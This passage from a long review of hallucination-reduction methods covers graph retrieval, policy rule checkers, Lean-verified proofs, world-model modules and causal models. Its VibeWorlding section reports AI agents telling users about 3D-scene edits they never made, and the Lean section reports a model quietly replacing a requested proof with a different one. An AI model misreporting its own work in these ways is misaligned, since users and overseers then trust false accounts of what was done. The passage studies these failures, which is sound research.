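| Summaries of large groups of items | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 19.3 |

Retrieving only triples, the closest of these methods to an exact lookup, scored far below plain text retrieval on all three sets. Han and colleagues trace this to gaps in the graphs, which contained only 65.8% of the names and terms in the answers for HotpotQA and 65.5% for Natural Questions. The best graph method, HippoRAG2, gained about three points over text retrieval on the questions that combine facts but lost almost four on Natural Questions. It uses its graph to choose passages and then gives the model the original text, so the benefit came from finding evidence that the model still had to read.

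The graph methods that scored well overall were also worse at abstaining. Text retrieval failed on 4% of the unanswerable questions, HippoRAG2 on 14%, and the method that retrieves summaries of large groups on 81%. Retrieving only triples did best on these questions, but a system that rarely finds an answer will do well on questions that have none. HippoRAG2's largest gain was on questions about the order of events, where its accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 30.7% for text retrieval.

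Following links may worsen abstention by bringing in loosely related text. *LinearRAG* (2025) reports that the context retrieved by existing graph methods scored 36.9–54.6% for relevance, compared with 62.9% for plain text retrieval. In its example, a question about the impacts of climate change brings up passages on economic policy. The paper proposes a competing graph method, so the researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses in the existing ones.

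Search agents reduce the need for a graph, since they can follow a chain of facts by searching repeatedly. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared text retrieval with five graph methods, giving the agents equal retrieval budgets. Repeated searching greatly improved text retrieval and narrowed its gap with the graphs, especially for agents trained to search by reinforcement learning. The graphs kept an advantage on complex questions that combine several facts, but building one is worthwhile only if enough people will query it.

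Results from a working system are less clear. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) tested an assistant for staff at a scientific facility. Removing the graph lowered the score by 6.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 5.0, so the graph may not have helped. Without its error-correction loop, the graph-based system had the highest hallucination rate of the five tested, 11.3%. The paper recommends that organisations invest in reranking before adding agents.

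These comparisons may underrate graphs if their questions are too simple. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that many multi-step questions only require linking facts, such as who founded the company Kjaer Weis and where that person was born. Explaining why the company failed in a particular market would require connecting information from financial reports with information about competitors and regulation. A graph might help gather that evidence, but the explanation would be the model's inference, not an exact result from the graph.

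### Checking an answer against rules

A rule checker tests a claim against a set of rules, such as a refund policy. Someone first writes the policy as logical formulas, often with a language model's help. When a chatbot drafts an answer, a model translates the answer and the facts of the case into formulas too. A program called a solver then checks whether the claim could be true and whether it could be false, given the rules and facts. If it can't be false, it follows from them. If it can't be true, it contradicts them. If it could be either, the rules and facts don't settle the matter.

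Suppose a shop refunds unopened goods returned within 30 days of delivery. A customer orders a kettle on 1 May, receives it on 6 May and returns it unopened on 3 June. That is 28 days after delivery, so the chatbot correctly says that a refund is due. If the formal version of the policy mistakenly counts from the date of purchase, the total is 33 days and the checker rejects the answer, even though its solver applied the formal rule correctly.

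Amazon Web Services sells a service of this type, called Automated Reasoning checks, and in August 2025 it advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy. That is the vendor's own best case. Because the solver's step is exact, the figure mostly measures how well the translation works, which will vary with the policy and with how customers phrase their questions. A useful independent test would use policies and questions the vendor had not seen, and would count separately how often the check passed wrong answers and how often it rejected right ones. Overall accuracy can be high even if the check catches no wrong answers. If only 2% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, a check that passed everything would be 98% accurate.

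### What a proof assistant proves

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs that a computer can check. A person or model supplies a formal statement and a proof, and Lean either accepts the proof or reports an error. If Lean accepts it, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, the definitions used and any assumptions in the statement. This holds only if the proof adds no axioms of its own and does not use the keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing step.

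A formal checker's guarantee that a proof is valid is far stronger than a language model's assessment of its own proof, but it doesn't show that the premises are true. Given the premises that every bird can fly and that penguins are birds, Lean will accept a proof that penguins can fly.

Lean's acceptance of a proof does not show that the formal statement means the same as the sentence it came from. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem, but a model that reported it as ordinary arithmetic would be wrong. Someone has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original sentence. This is usually much less work than checking the proof by hand, which is a large part of why Lean is useful.

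### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model received roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that the release includes Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported from the repository that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by late November.

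OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

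Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but this is not an estimate of its error rate, because experts had had only a day to look. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

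The results that do have a Lean proof raise a different problem, which *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates with a short example. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relies on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being non-negative. At x = 0, the first factor is −1 and so is the product, but the original expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

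The researchers asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. The statement now had a valid proof, but the original argument was still wrong. A user who saw only that the code had passed could easily conclude that the original argument was right.

The way such systems work makes the Lean proof more likely to differ from the written argument. The model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the formal statement, and no step compares the code with the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one.

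Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In one place, OpenAI's paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, which makes it a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code derive different bounds by different methods.

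The researchers do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A reader who only wants to know whether the main theorem holds can rely on the Lean proof, provided that its formal statement is right, but not one who wants to use the paper's m + 4 bound in other work, because Lean verified something weaker. The mismatch resembles a citation to a real source that doesn't support the claim attached to it.

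Translating the Lean proof back into English would not solve this, because someone would still have to check the new text against both the code and the original paper. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve. That rules out a perfect automatic translator for all possible texts. Experts can still check a particular theorem, and the result gives no estimate of how often current models mistranslate.

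### How much of an ordinary answer these tools can check

Suppose a chatbot tells a tourist, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It is 330 metres tall, more than three times the height of the tower that houses Big Ben. You can get a refund if you cancel before the deadline. Go early to avoid the queues. The best view of Paris is from the Montparnasse Tower."

This contains six claims, of which the tools could check at most four. A knowledge graph could check the opening date and the height, and a line of code could compare the two towers. A rule checker could check the claim about the refund if someone had encoded the ticket terms. Checking the advice about queues would require visitor records or written reports, and "best view" is a matter of taste.

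In practice, the tools would correctly check fewer claims. The graphs that Han and colleagues built had about 65% coverage. If the necessary facts were available in formal form for the same share of the checkable claims, and translation succeeded 90% of the time, the tools would correctly check about 39% of all the claims (4/6 × 0.65 × 0.9). These inputs are illustrative, and the share depends heavily on the type of text. It could be close to 100% for a summary of a sales database and close to zero for advice about a difficult conversation with a relative. Even in mathematics, where every claim can in principle be checked formally, fewer than half of OpenAI's main results had a Lean proof seven weeks after their release.

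A system that uses these tools should therefore mark which claims they checked. If it labels the whole answer "verified" because the date, the height and the refund passed, the tourist cannot tell that no tool checked the advice about the queues.

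## Adding a model of the world's state

A database returns stored facts exactly, but it won't show where a parcel is now if nobody has updated the record since the parcel left the warehouse. To work that out, a system has to start from a known situation and infer how later events changed it. A *world-model module* is a separate component that does this for a language model by keeping an explicit description of the situation and updating it after each event.

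### States, actions and a transition rule

The module's *state*, s, lists the facts that matter in the domain, such as where each object is. An *action*, a, is an event that can change the state. The *transition rule*, T(s′|s,a), gives the probability that the next state will be s′ if action a happens in state s. A language model usually translates sentences into states and actions, then translates the resulting state back into a sentence.

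The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which the model also predicts what an agent will observe and the reward it will receive. If the agent can't see the whole state, the model has to infer the hidden part from earlier observations and actions.

Suppose a key is in a box in the kitchen, and a lamp is in the study. Ana carries the box to the study. Ben takes the lamp to the kitchen. Ana then carries the box to the bedroom. Where is the key?

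No sentence in the story puts the key in the bedroom. A language model that works from the text alone has to connect the key with the box and then pick the box's latest location over two earlier ones. Current models would probably manage this with three moves, but the task gets harder with dozens of moves and objects. A module would instead keep a table:

| Event | Box | Key | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
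| Start | Kitchen | In the box | Study |
| move(box, study) | Study | In the box | Study |
| move(lamp, kitchen) | Study | In the box | Kitchen |
| move(box, bedroom) | Bedroom | In the box | Kitchen |

Under the transition rule, move(x, r) sets the location of x to r and changes nothing else, so one next state has a probability of 1 and all others have 0. To find the key, software looks up "key" and finds the box, then looks up "box" and finds the bedroom. This takes two lookups however long the story is.

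The table is accurate only if the translation is correct. If the language model had entered the key's starting location as "kitchen" instead of "in the box", the rule would have left the key in the kitchen through every move.

### Four designs

The simplest design uses one language model both to propose actions and to describe the state that would follow each one, without a separate program. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of this kind, called RAP. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, the model describes where the blocks are after each move. RAP explores many sequences of moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on sequences that have scored well so far. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, each step's score is r₁^α × r₂^(1−α), where r₁ is how likely the model considers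 the action and r₂ is how far the action advances the task. With α at 0.5, values of 0.4 and 0.9 give a score of 0.6.

The survey reports that RAP improves accuracy on Blocksworld and logic problems. However, RAP searches only within the model's own descriptions, so it can find a plan that fits the description very well but not the actual situation.

LLM+P, a 2023 system, takes the state and the transition rule out of the language model. The language model translates the problem into PDDL, a language for planning problems, and an ordinary planning program finds the steps. A person writes the rules beforehand. A rule for moving an object could look like this:

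```
(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?from ?to)
  :precondition (in ?x ?from)
  :effect (and (in ?x ?to) (not (in ?x ?from))))
```

The planner can move an object only from the location given in the description. Any plan it finds will work if the rules and the description are correct.

Wong and colleagues proposed in 2023 using language models to translate sentences into probabilistic programs, which can represent uncertainty. Suppose the box has a hole, and each time someone carries it away there is a 10% chance that the key falls out and stays behind. After both moves, the key is in the bedroom with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, in the study with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and in the kitchen with probability 10%. If Ben then searches the kitchen and finds no key, the program drops that 10% and rescales the rest, which raises the probability of the bedroom to 81/90 = 90%. This calculation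 is exact, but the 10% chance of the key falling out may be the language model's guess.

A learned transition model gets its rule from recorded examples of actions and their results. It can be a language model with extra training or a much smaller network.

| Design | Where the transition rule comes from | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model (RAP) | The model's general training | It describes the next state wrongly |
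| Planner (LLM+P) | A person | The translation is wrong, or the rules leave something out |
| Probabilistic program | A program that the language model writes | The program or its probabilities are wrong |
| Learned transition model | Recorded examples | The situation is unlike the examples |

### Learning the rule from examples

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained small language models to predict how five simulated environments respond to actions. The environments cover household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). For all except StableToolBench, the training data were records of GPT-4o attempting tasks. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B after this training with the best of seven larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The larger models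 were given only three examples in the prompt. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's response exactly.

| Environment | Best prompted model | Trained Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | – |

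The consistency ratio measures whether sequences of predictions are good enough to act on. An agent attempts a task inside the trained model, and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment. They then divide the success rate on replay by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment directly. In WebShop, the average success rates were 20.1% on replay and 30.2% when acting directly. Because the ratio compares only success rates, a high value doesn't mean that every predicted state was right.

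The near-perfect scores also depended on the full description of the initial state that the model received in ALFWorld and SciWorld. This description can include things the agent can't see, such as what is in a closed drawer. A system that had to work out the initial state from a user's message would probably do worse.

The benefits depended on the amount and variety of training data. In ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 recorded attempts, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of the rules. Accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 attempts in WebShop and was still improving at 160,000 examples in StableToolBench. The records also had to cover the kinds of mistakes that agents make. When GPT-4o produced all the SciWorld training data, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o mini was 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when four different agents produced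 the same amount of data.

Li and colleagues then used the WebShop model to check purchases, which an agent can't undo. The agent simulated the checkout and bought the item only if the model predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to 50. Stronger agents gained less, at most 2.8 points for GPT-5 and 4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

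A transition model can also help during training. The 2026 conference version of *From Word to World* reports a 15% gain on SciWorld for agents that learned to predict the environment before learning to act in it.

### How errors accumulate

If a model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 98% accuracy per step, it would get every step right in 82% of 10-step predictions, 36% of 50-step predictions and 13% of 100-step predictions. By the same formula, the trained model's 98.6% accuracy in SciWorld would give it a 49% chance of getting 50 steps right, and its 79.1% accuracy in WebShop would give it about a 10% chance of getting ten steps right.

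Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that gets one fact wrong will often use that error in its next prediction. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) simulated a planning agent whose error rate rose from 24.0% at the first step to 39.3% at the tenth. *From Word to World* measured single-step accuracy by giving the model the true history each time, an advantage that a model doesn't have when it continues from its own predictions.

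The chance of a perfect 50-step prediction is a poor estimate of the chance that a 50-step plan works, because some errors do no harm. For example, a transition model might get a product's description slightly wrong without changing which product the agent should buy.

### What observation corrects

A system works in a *closed loop* if it compares its state with what it observes and corrects any difference. Observation limits how long an error lasts, but it doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

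If a module is 98% accurate per step and never recovers from an error by itself, its state is right 62% of the time on average over 50 steps without observation. Giving it the true state after every ten steps raises the average to 90%, and doing so after every step raises it to 98%. In all three cases, there is a 64% chance of at least one error over the 50 steps.

In *From Word to World*, starting the simulation from real search results nearly removed the drift in WebShop. The trained model was poor at simulating search results itself, and GPT-4o's consistency ratio was 0.56. With real results, the ratio rose to almost 1. This approach combines retrieval with simulation, because the real page supplies facts that no transition rule could predict and the model predicts what a click would do.

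Observations are often partial. If Ana walks into the bedroom and sees the closed box, she can confirm the box's location but not the key's.

Song and Cai's method, Hybrid World-Model Planning, adds a check before each action. The state is a graph of tasks, each of which is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. A small network, trained on true transitions, predicts the result of each available action. The language model sees the most promising and the riskiest of these predictions, chooses an action and makes its own prediction. Software then computes

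agreement = (tasks that both expect to change) / (tasks that either expects to change)

If the language model predicts that tasks A and B will change and the network predicts B and C, the agreement is 1/3. Low agreement makes the language model revise its prediction or its action, and moderate agreement makes the system treat the action as riskier. After the action, the system observes the real state and starts again. The formula compares only which tasks are predicted to change, so agreement would still be perfect if one model predicted that a task would be completed and the other that it would fail.

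The hybrid completed 83.8% of tasks, an agent that replanned without the network completed 66.8%, and the best planner that used only the network completed 62.5%. These figures come mostly from a simulator that imitates GPT-4o mini, including how often it responds well to a correction, so the size of the gain depends on whether that simulated rate is accurate.

With the real GPT-4o mini, both versions completed every task in one set of tests. The hybrid cut the share of wrongly predicted task statuses from 17.6% to 3.5% but used about 20% more tokens. Wrong predictions probably did the ordinary agent little harm because it could see the true state before choosing its next action. Another table, also of live runs, gives success rates of 75.5% and 79.5% on one of the same benchmarks. The 100% figures may cover only completed runs, but the paper doesn't explain why the two tables differ.

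### Consistent answers from a wrong state

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults that people often group together as hallucination. A system can contradict itself, or it can be wrong about the world. An explicit state helps prevent contradictions because every answer comes from the same record, but the record itself can still be wrong.

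In the earlier example, the table wrongly gives the key's location as "kitchen". If a user asks where the key is, whether it is in the bedroom and which objects are in the kitchen, the module's answers will all agree and all be wrong. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard makes a model abstain if two of its answers differ, so it would not catch this error. A language model without the module might have given answers that differed, which would have triggered the safeguard.

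Alaswad and colleagues argue that an explicit state still has an advantage, because software can compare it with new evidence. If the state places the key in the kitchen and Ben finds no key there, the mismatch is obvious. But this works only if someone checks, and if the system gives the observation priority over its record. Retrieval requires the same choice when a passage contradicts the model's memory.

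### Testing statements against a known world

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) turns the reference-world definition of hallucination into a benchmark covering rooms on a grid, chess positions and records of software work in a Linux terminal. A program computes the right answers for the grid and chess, while GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions and answers based on records of how the files had changed.

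GPT-5.5 with reasoning had the lowest overall error rate in all three worlds. The table gives the percentage of its answers that were false.

| What the question requires | Grid | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is in view | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Remembering earlier states | 5.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Working out causes or effects | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Recognising that the answer can't be known | 0.1 | – | 23.1 |
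| Combining several sources | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

On the grid, the hardest questions were about the effects of fire, flooding and other mechanisms. At one level, models had to predict which squares would still be passable at a later time as water spread. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors at this level, while o3 got 43.3% of the questions wrong. In chess, o3 got only 2% of the cause-and-effect questions wrong, while Opus 4.6 got half wrong without reasoning and 48% wrong with it. A good result in one domain is therefore weak evidence that a model can simulate another.

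More reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised Opus 4.6's error rate on the grid's cause-and-effect questions from 20.1% to 25.2%, perhaps because a longer chain of reasoning offers more chances to invent an intermediate state. But in the terminal, Sonnet 4.6 improved steadily with more reasoning. Comparisons between models with and without reasoning are uneven, because the reasoning models could write up to 16,000 tokens before answering and the others only 256.

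Written information sometimes increased errors even when it was true. On one grid level, Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% of the time with an accurate one. On other levels, boards or signposts contradicted what the model could see, and strong models' answers still partly followed them. Models often did better when they answered while moving through the grid than when they read a record of the same route, though answering while moving made some memory questions harder.

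The benchmark tests language models without modules. A simulator of the grid could answer the flooding question exactly, so the results show where a module could help, but they don't show that a language model would translate the question correctly or use the simulator's answer. For the terminal questions with no knowable answer, a module could support an abstention only if its state had an entry for "unknown".

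### Reports of edits that never happened

A language model can misreport the world's state even when the correct state is in its context. *VibeWorlding* (Ning, Ye et al., 2026) tested agents that build and edit 3D scenes. An agent can find, add, move, rotate and delete objects. After each edit, it receives an updated list of objects and their positions, and five pictures of the scene. When it finishes, it tells the user what it did.

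Professional 3D artists compared these reports with the resulting scenes without knowing which model had produced each scene. In 69.2% of its reports, Claude Opus 4.8 claimed at least one edit it had not made, the highest rate among the leading models, compared with 38.9% for GPT-5.5 and 11.1% for Qwen3.8-Max. Opus 4.8's reports still scored 4.54 out of 5 for helpfulness, one of the highest scores, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt them.

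The artists judged reports only for scenes without visible physical faults, and the published percentages fit 18 false reports out of 26 for Opus 4.8. With a sample this small, the true rate of false reports could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 83%.

The researchers also trained two open models, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before training | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
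|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model (30 billion parameters) | 29.2% | 62.5% | 9.2% |
| Smaller model (8 billion parameters) | 13.0% | 76.0% | 45.5% |

The worked examples more than doubled the larger model's rate of false reports, to 62.5%, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 9.2%. The smaller model ended with more false reports than it started with. Its reports before training were also among the least helpful, so it may have made fewer false ones then because it claimed less.

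A model's reports of its edits can become more accurate because it describes its work better or because it makes more of the edits it reports. Reinforcement learning mainly rewarded good scenes, and the share of the larger model's scenes that did what the user asked rose from 29.2% to 78.5%. Much of the improvement in its reports may therefore have come from better editing.

A simple program could catch many of these errors by comparing the list of objects before and after the session. If the list still contains a tree that the agent says it removed, the report is false. An explicit state makes this check possible, but the system has to use the state to check the final report as well as to choose actions.

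### Is predicting text enough?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that models trained on text lack a grounded understanding of the physical world. As Zidan and colleagues describe his position, text is a narrow stream of discrete symbols, while the physical world is continuous and far richer. LeCun would put a world model at the centre of an AI system, where it would fill in missing information about the present and predict the results of imagined actions. His proposed design, JEPA, predicts compressed representations of what comes next instead of generating it in full.

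Alaswad and colleagues add that text is a partial record of events, so different situations can produce the same words. "The box is in the study" is true whether or not the key is inside, and reading more descriptions may never show whether it is. They also argue that next-token training doesn't require a model to keep a consistent state, even if it sometimes learns to.

Their experiment only weakly supports this argument. They invented a game called FLUX, wrote its rules in English and converted them into a simulator. Agents trained in the simulator won about 79% of their games, compared with 11% for language models that played from text. Only the agents had practised the game, which may explain part of the gap. A fairer test would give a language model the same practice or the simulator's state at every turn.

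The opposing view is that next-token prediction can itself teach a transition rule. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a record of interaction can be a single sequence of states and actions. A model has to learn what an action does to predict the text of the next state, and it learns how to behave by predicting the text of the next action. Ordinary pretraining on book-like text may teach some of this, and training on interaction records improves it.

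*From Word to World* supports this reply for the environments it tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 77% of ALFWorld's responses when given three examples, so it had already learned something useful about how such environments work. A much smaller model with an ordinary language-model architecture reached 99.9% after training on interaction records, which suggests that what had been missing there was data about actions and their results.

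But ALFWorld's responses are short texts that a program generates from fixed rules. LeCun's claim is about the physical world, where much of what matters is never written down. Neither success in a text environment nor failure in FLUX shows whether he is right. Researchers have also found internal world models in networks trained on game moves, which is a separate kind of evidence.

### Planning success and factual claims

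Nearly all the evidence for world-model modules concerns whether an agent completes a task, such as stacking blocks, buying the right product or finishing a workflow. HalluWorld and VibeWorlding count false statements, but only about small worlds that a program or an annotator can inspect completely. Neither compares a system with and without a module. None of these studies measures whether a module improves the accuracy of answers to open-ended questions about the real world.

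Song and Cai's test on a knowledge graph comes closest. GPT-4o mini had to follow links between real-world facts, and the hybrid method raised its success rate from 83.3% to 87.2% while using about 75% more tokens. The share of wrong status predictions fell from 88.8% to 79.7%. The system usually reached its goal even though most of these predictions were wrong, so task success can be a very poor guide to whether a system's intermediate predictions are true.

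A module also has little to compute when the answer is a single recorded fact, such as the winner of a Nobel Prize. It can help more when events follow known rules and someone records them, as with stock in a warehouse or the progress of an insurance claim. A useful experiment would give two systems the same records, add a module to one, and count the false statements in each system's answers.

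## Adding a causal model

A transition rule predicts what an action will do, but someone has to know the rule. Often the only evidence for the rule is a record of past cases in which doctors or managers chose the actions. Their reasons for choosing can make the worse of two actions look better. A causal model represents those reasons explicitly, so that a program can separate them from the action's effect.

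### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions into three levels, each needing more information than the one before. Suppose a hospital has two treatments for kidney stones, A and B.

| Level | Question | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often did treatment succeed for patients who had A? | Records |
| Intervention | How often would it succeed if every patient had A? | An experiment, or records and a causal graph |
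| Counterfactual | Would A have worked for this patient, for whom B failed? | Usually the equations behind the graph too |

Pearl writes the first quantity as P(success|A) and the second as P(success|do(A)). The *do-operator* means someone sets the treatment to A regardless of the patient's condition.

A *structural causal model* consists of a graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable. The hospital's model could be:

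size = f₁(u₁)
treatment = f₂(size, u₂)
outcome = f₃(size, treatment, u₃)

The u terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as a surgeon's habits, and are assumed to be unrelated to one another. To compute the effect of do(A), a program replaces the second equation with "treatment = A" and keeps the other two. Stone size still affects the outcome but no longer affects who gets which treatment.

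### The kidney-stone data

These figures come from a 1986 study by Charig and colleagues. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B was a newer procedure done through a small puncture.

| Stones | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on both small and large stones, but B did better overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Large stones are harder to treat by either method, and doctors used A for most of them. Only 25% of the patients given A had small stones, compared with 77% of those given B.

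To remove this imbalance, a program weights the success rates by how common each size is among all 700 patients (51% small, 49% large):

P(success|do(A)) = Σ_z P(success|A,z) P(z) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

P(success|do(B)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

Here z is the stone size. The totals in the table use P(z|A) and P(z|B) instead of P(z), so they compare treatments given to different mixes of patients. With the same mix, A does better by about five percentage points.

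A retrieval system could find the totals, report them correctly and conclude that B works better. If its source draws the same conclusion, the answer is fully grounded and would pass a citation check. Retrieving the breakdown by size would help only if the model could interpret it correctly.

We still can't tell from the adjusted figures whether A would have worked for a patient with a large stone for whom B failed, which is a counterfactual question. Among patients with large stones, B fails for 31% and A succeeds for 73%. The two treatments might fail for mostly the same people, or A might work for everyone for whom B fails. The probability that A would have worked for that patient could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 100%. A chatbot that said "A would probably have cured you" would be claiming more than the data support.

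### The same numbers with a different graph

The adjustment is correct only if stone size is a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose the rows of the table instead recorded the size of the fragments left after the first session, and doctors had assigned the treatments at random. The treatment would then affect fragment size, which would affect the outcome. Leaving small fragments would be part of how B works, so adjusting for their size would remove some of B's benefit from the comparison. The totals would then be the right comparison, and B would be better.

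Both graphs fit the numbers equally well, so no calculation from the table can distinguish the two cases. We can distinguish them because we also know that doctors measured the stones before they chose a treatment.

Data can expose some other mistakes. If the graph had no arrow from size to treatment, a solver would not adjust for size and would recommend B. But that graph implies that small stones were equally common in both groups, when in fact 25% of patients in one group and 77% in the other had them.

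An omitted variable is harder to detect. If doctors also considered the patient's general health, which affects recovery, adjusting for size alone might not be enough. A solver can report that the records don't determine the effect, and the system can then abstain, but only if the graph includes health as an unmeasured confounder. Otherwise, the solver returns 83% and 78% with no warning.

### Connecting a language model to a solver

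In a system with a causal module, the language model identifies the variables, proposes a causal graph and translates the user's question for a solver. The solver computes the answer, and the language model puts it into words. As with formal checkers, the computation is exact only for the input the solver receives.

| Step | Possible failure with the kidney stones |
|---|---|
| Identify the variables | The model omits stone size because the retrieved article doesn't mention it |
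| Propose a graph | The model draws the arrow from treatment to size |
| Translate the question | It turns "Which works better?" into P(success\|A) instead of P(success\|do(A)) |
| Compute | The solver is exact, but its data may be wrong or too few |
| Word the result | The model presents an average for all patients as a prediction for one |

In *CounterBench*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined where language models go wrong when they reason without a solver. They wrote 1,200 counterfactual questions about invented things with names such as "Ziklo", and sorted the errors that models made when given step-by-step instructions. In 86% of these errors, the model had identified the causal links correctly but worked out the consequences wrongly, which is the step a solver does well. But the questions state every link outright ("X causes V1"), whereas a medical article may not, so errors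 in the causal graph would probably be more common in practice.

### Graphs proposed by language models

Medical texts often contain background knowledge that is missing from the table, such as the stage at which doctors measure stones. A language model might therefore be able to propose a good graph without seeing any data. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, tested this on six known graphs, one based on the kidney-stone study. For each pair of variables, they asked in five wordings whether one caused the other.

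GPT-4's graphs for the kidney-stone variables needed an average of 2.8 corrections to match the reference graph, while GPT-3's needed 2.2. A correction adds, removes or reverses an arrow. If the reference graph has the three arrows described above, a graph with no arrows would have needed three corrections. GPT-3's graphs could also change considerably with the wording of the question.

Asking about one pair at a time has drawbacks even with a better model. A model's answer that smoking causes early death may be correct, but the graph should have no direct arrow between the two if the whole effect runs through diseases already in the graph. Separate answers can also form a loop, in which A causes B, B causes C and C causes A. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which tested newer open models on six published graphs, acknowledges that its method does not prevent loops.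 It also notes that published graphs reflect their creators' choices about detail, so an arrow missing from the reference is not always false.

A model may also have memorised the reference graph. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked GPT-5-nano to recite several well-known graphs. The model reproduced Asia, a small teaching example about lung disease, almost perfectly, leaving out one variable. For another graph, it got only two of 15 arrows right. *DMCD* (2026), which has a language model draft graphs from descriptions of the variables, checked its own tests for memorisation and found no evidence of it. Memorisation therefore seems to depend on how famous the graph is.

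*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) avoids the problem by assembling random graphs from real cause-and-effect pairs. A model's training data may include the individual pairs, but it is very unlikely to include the whole graph. Scores on these graphs should therefore predict how a model would do with a hospital's own variables better than scores on Asia do.

### Corr2Cause: from correlations to causes

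Statistics can sometimes show which of two variables causes the other. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a benchmark that tests whether models can work this out. Each question labels two to six variables with letters, lists which of them are correlated or independent, and gives a causal statement. The model has to say whether the statement must be true.

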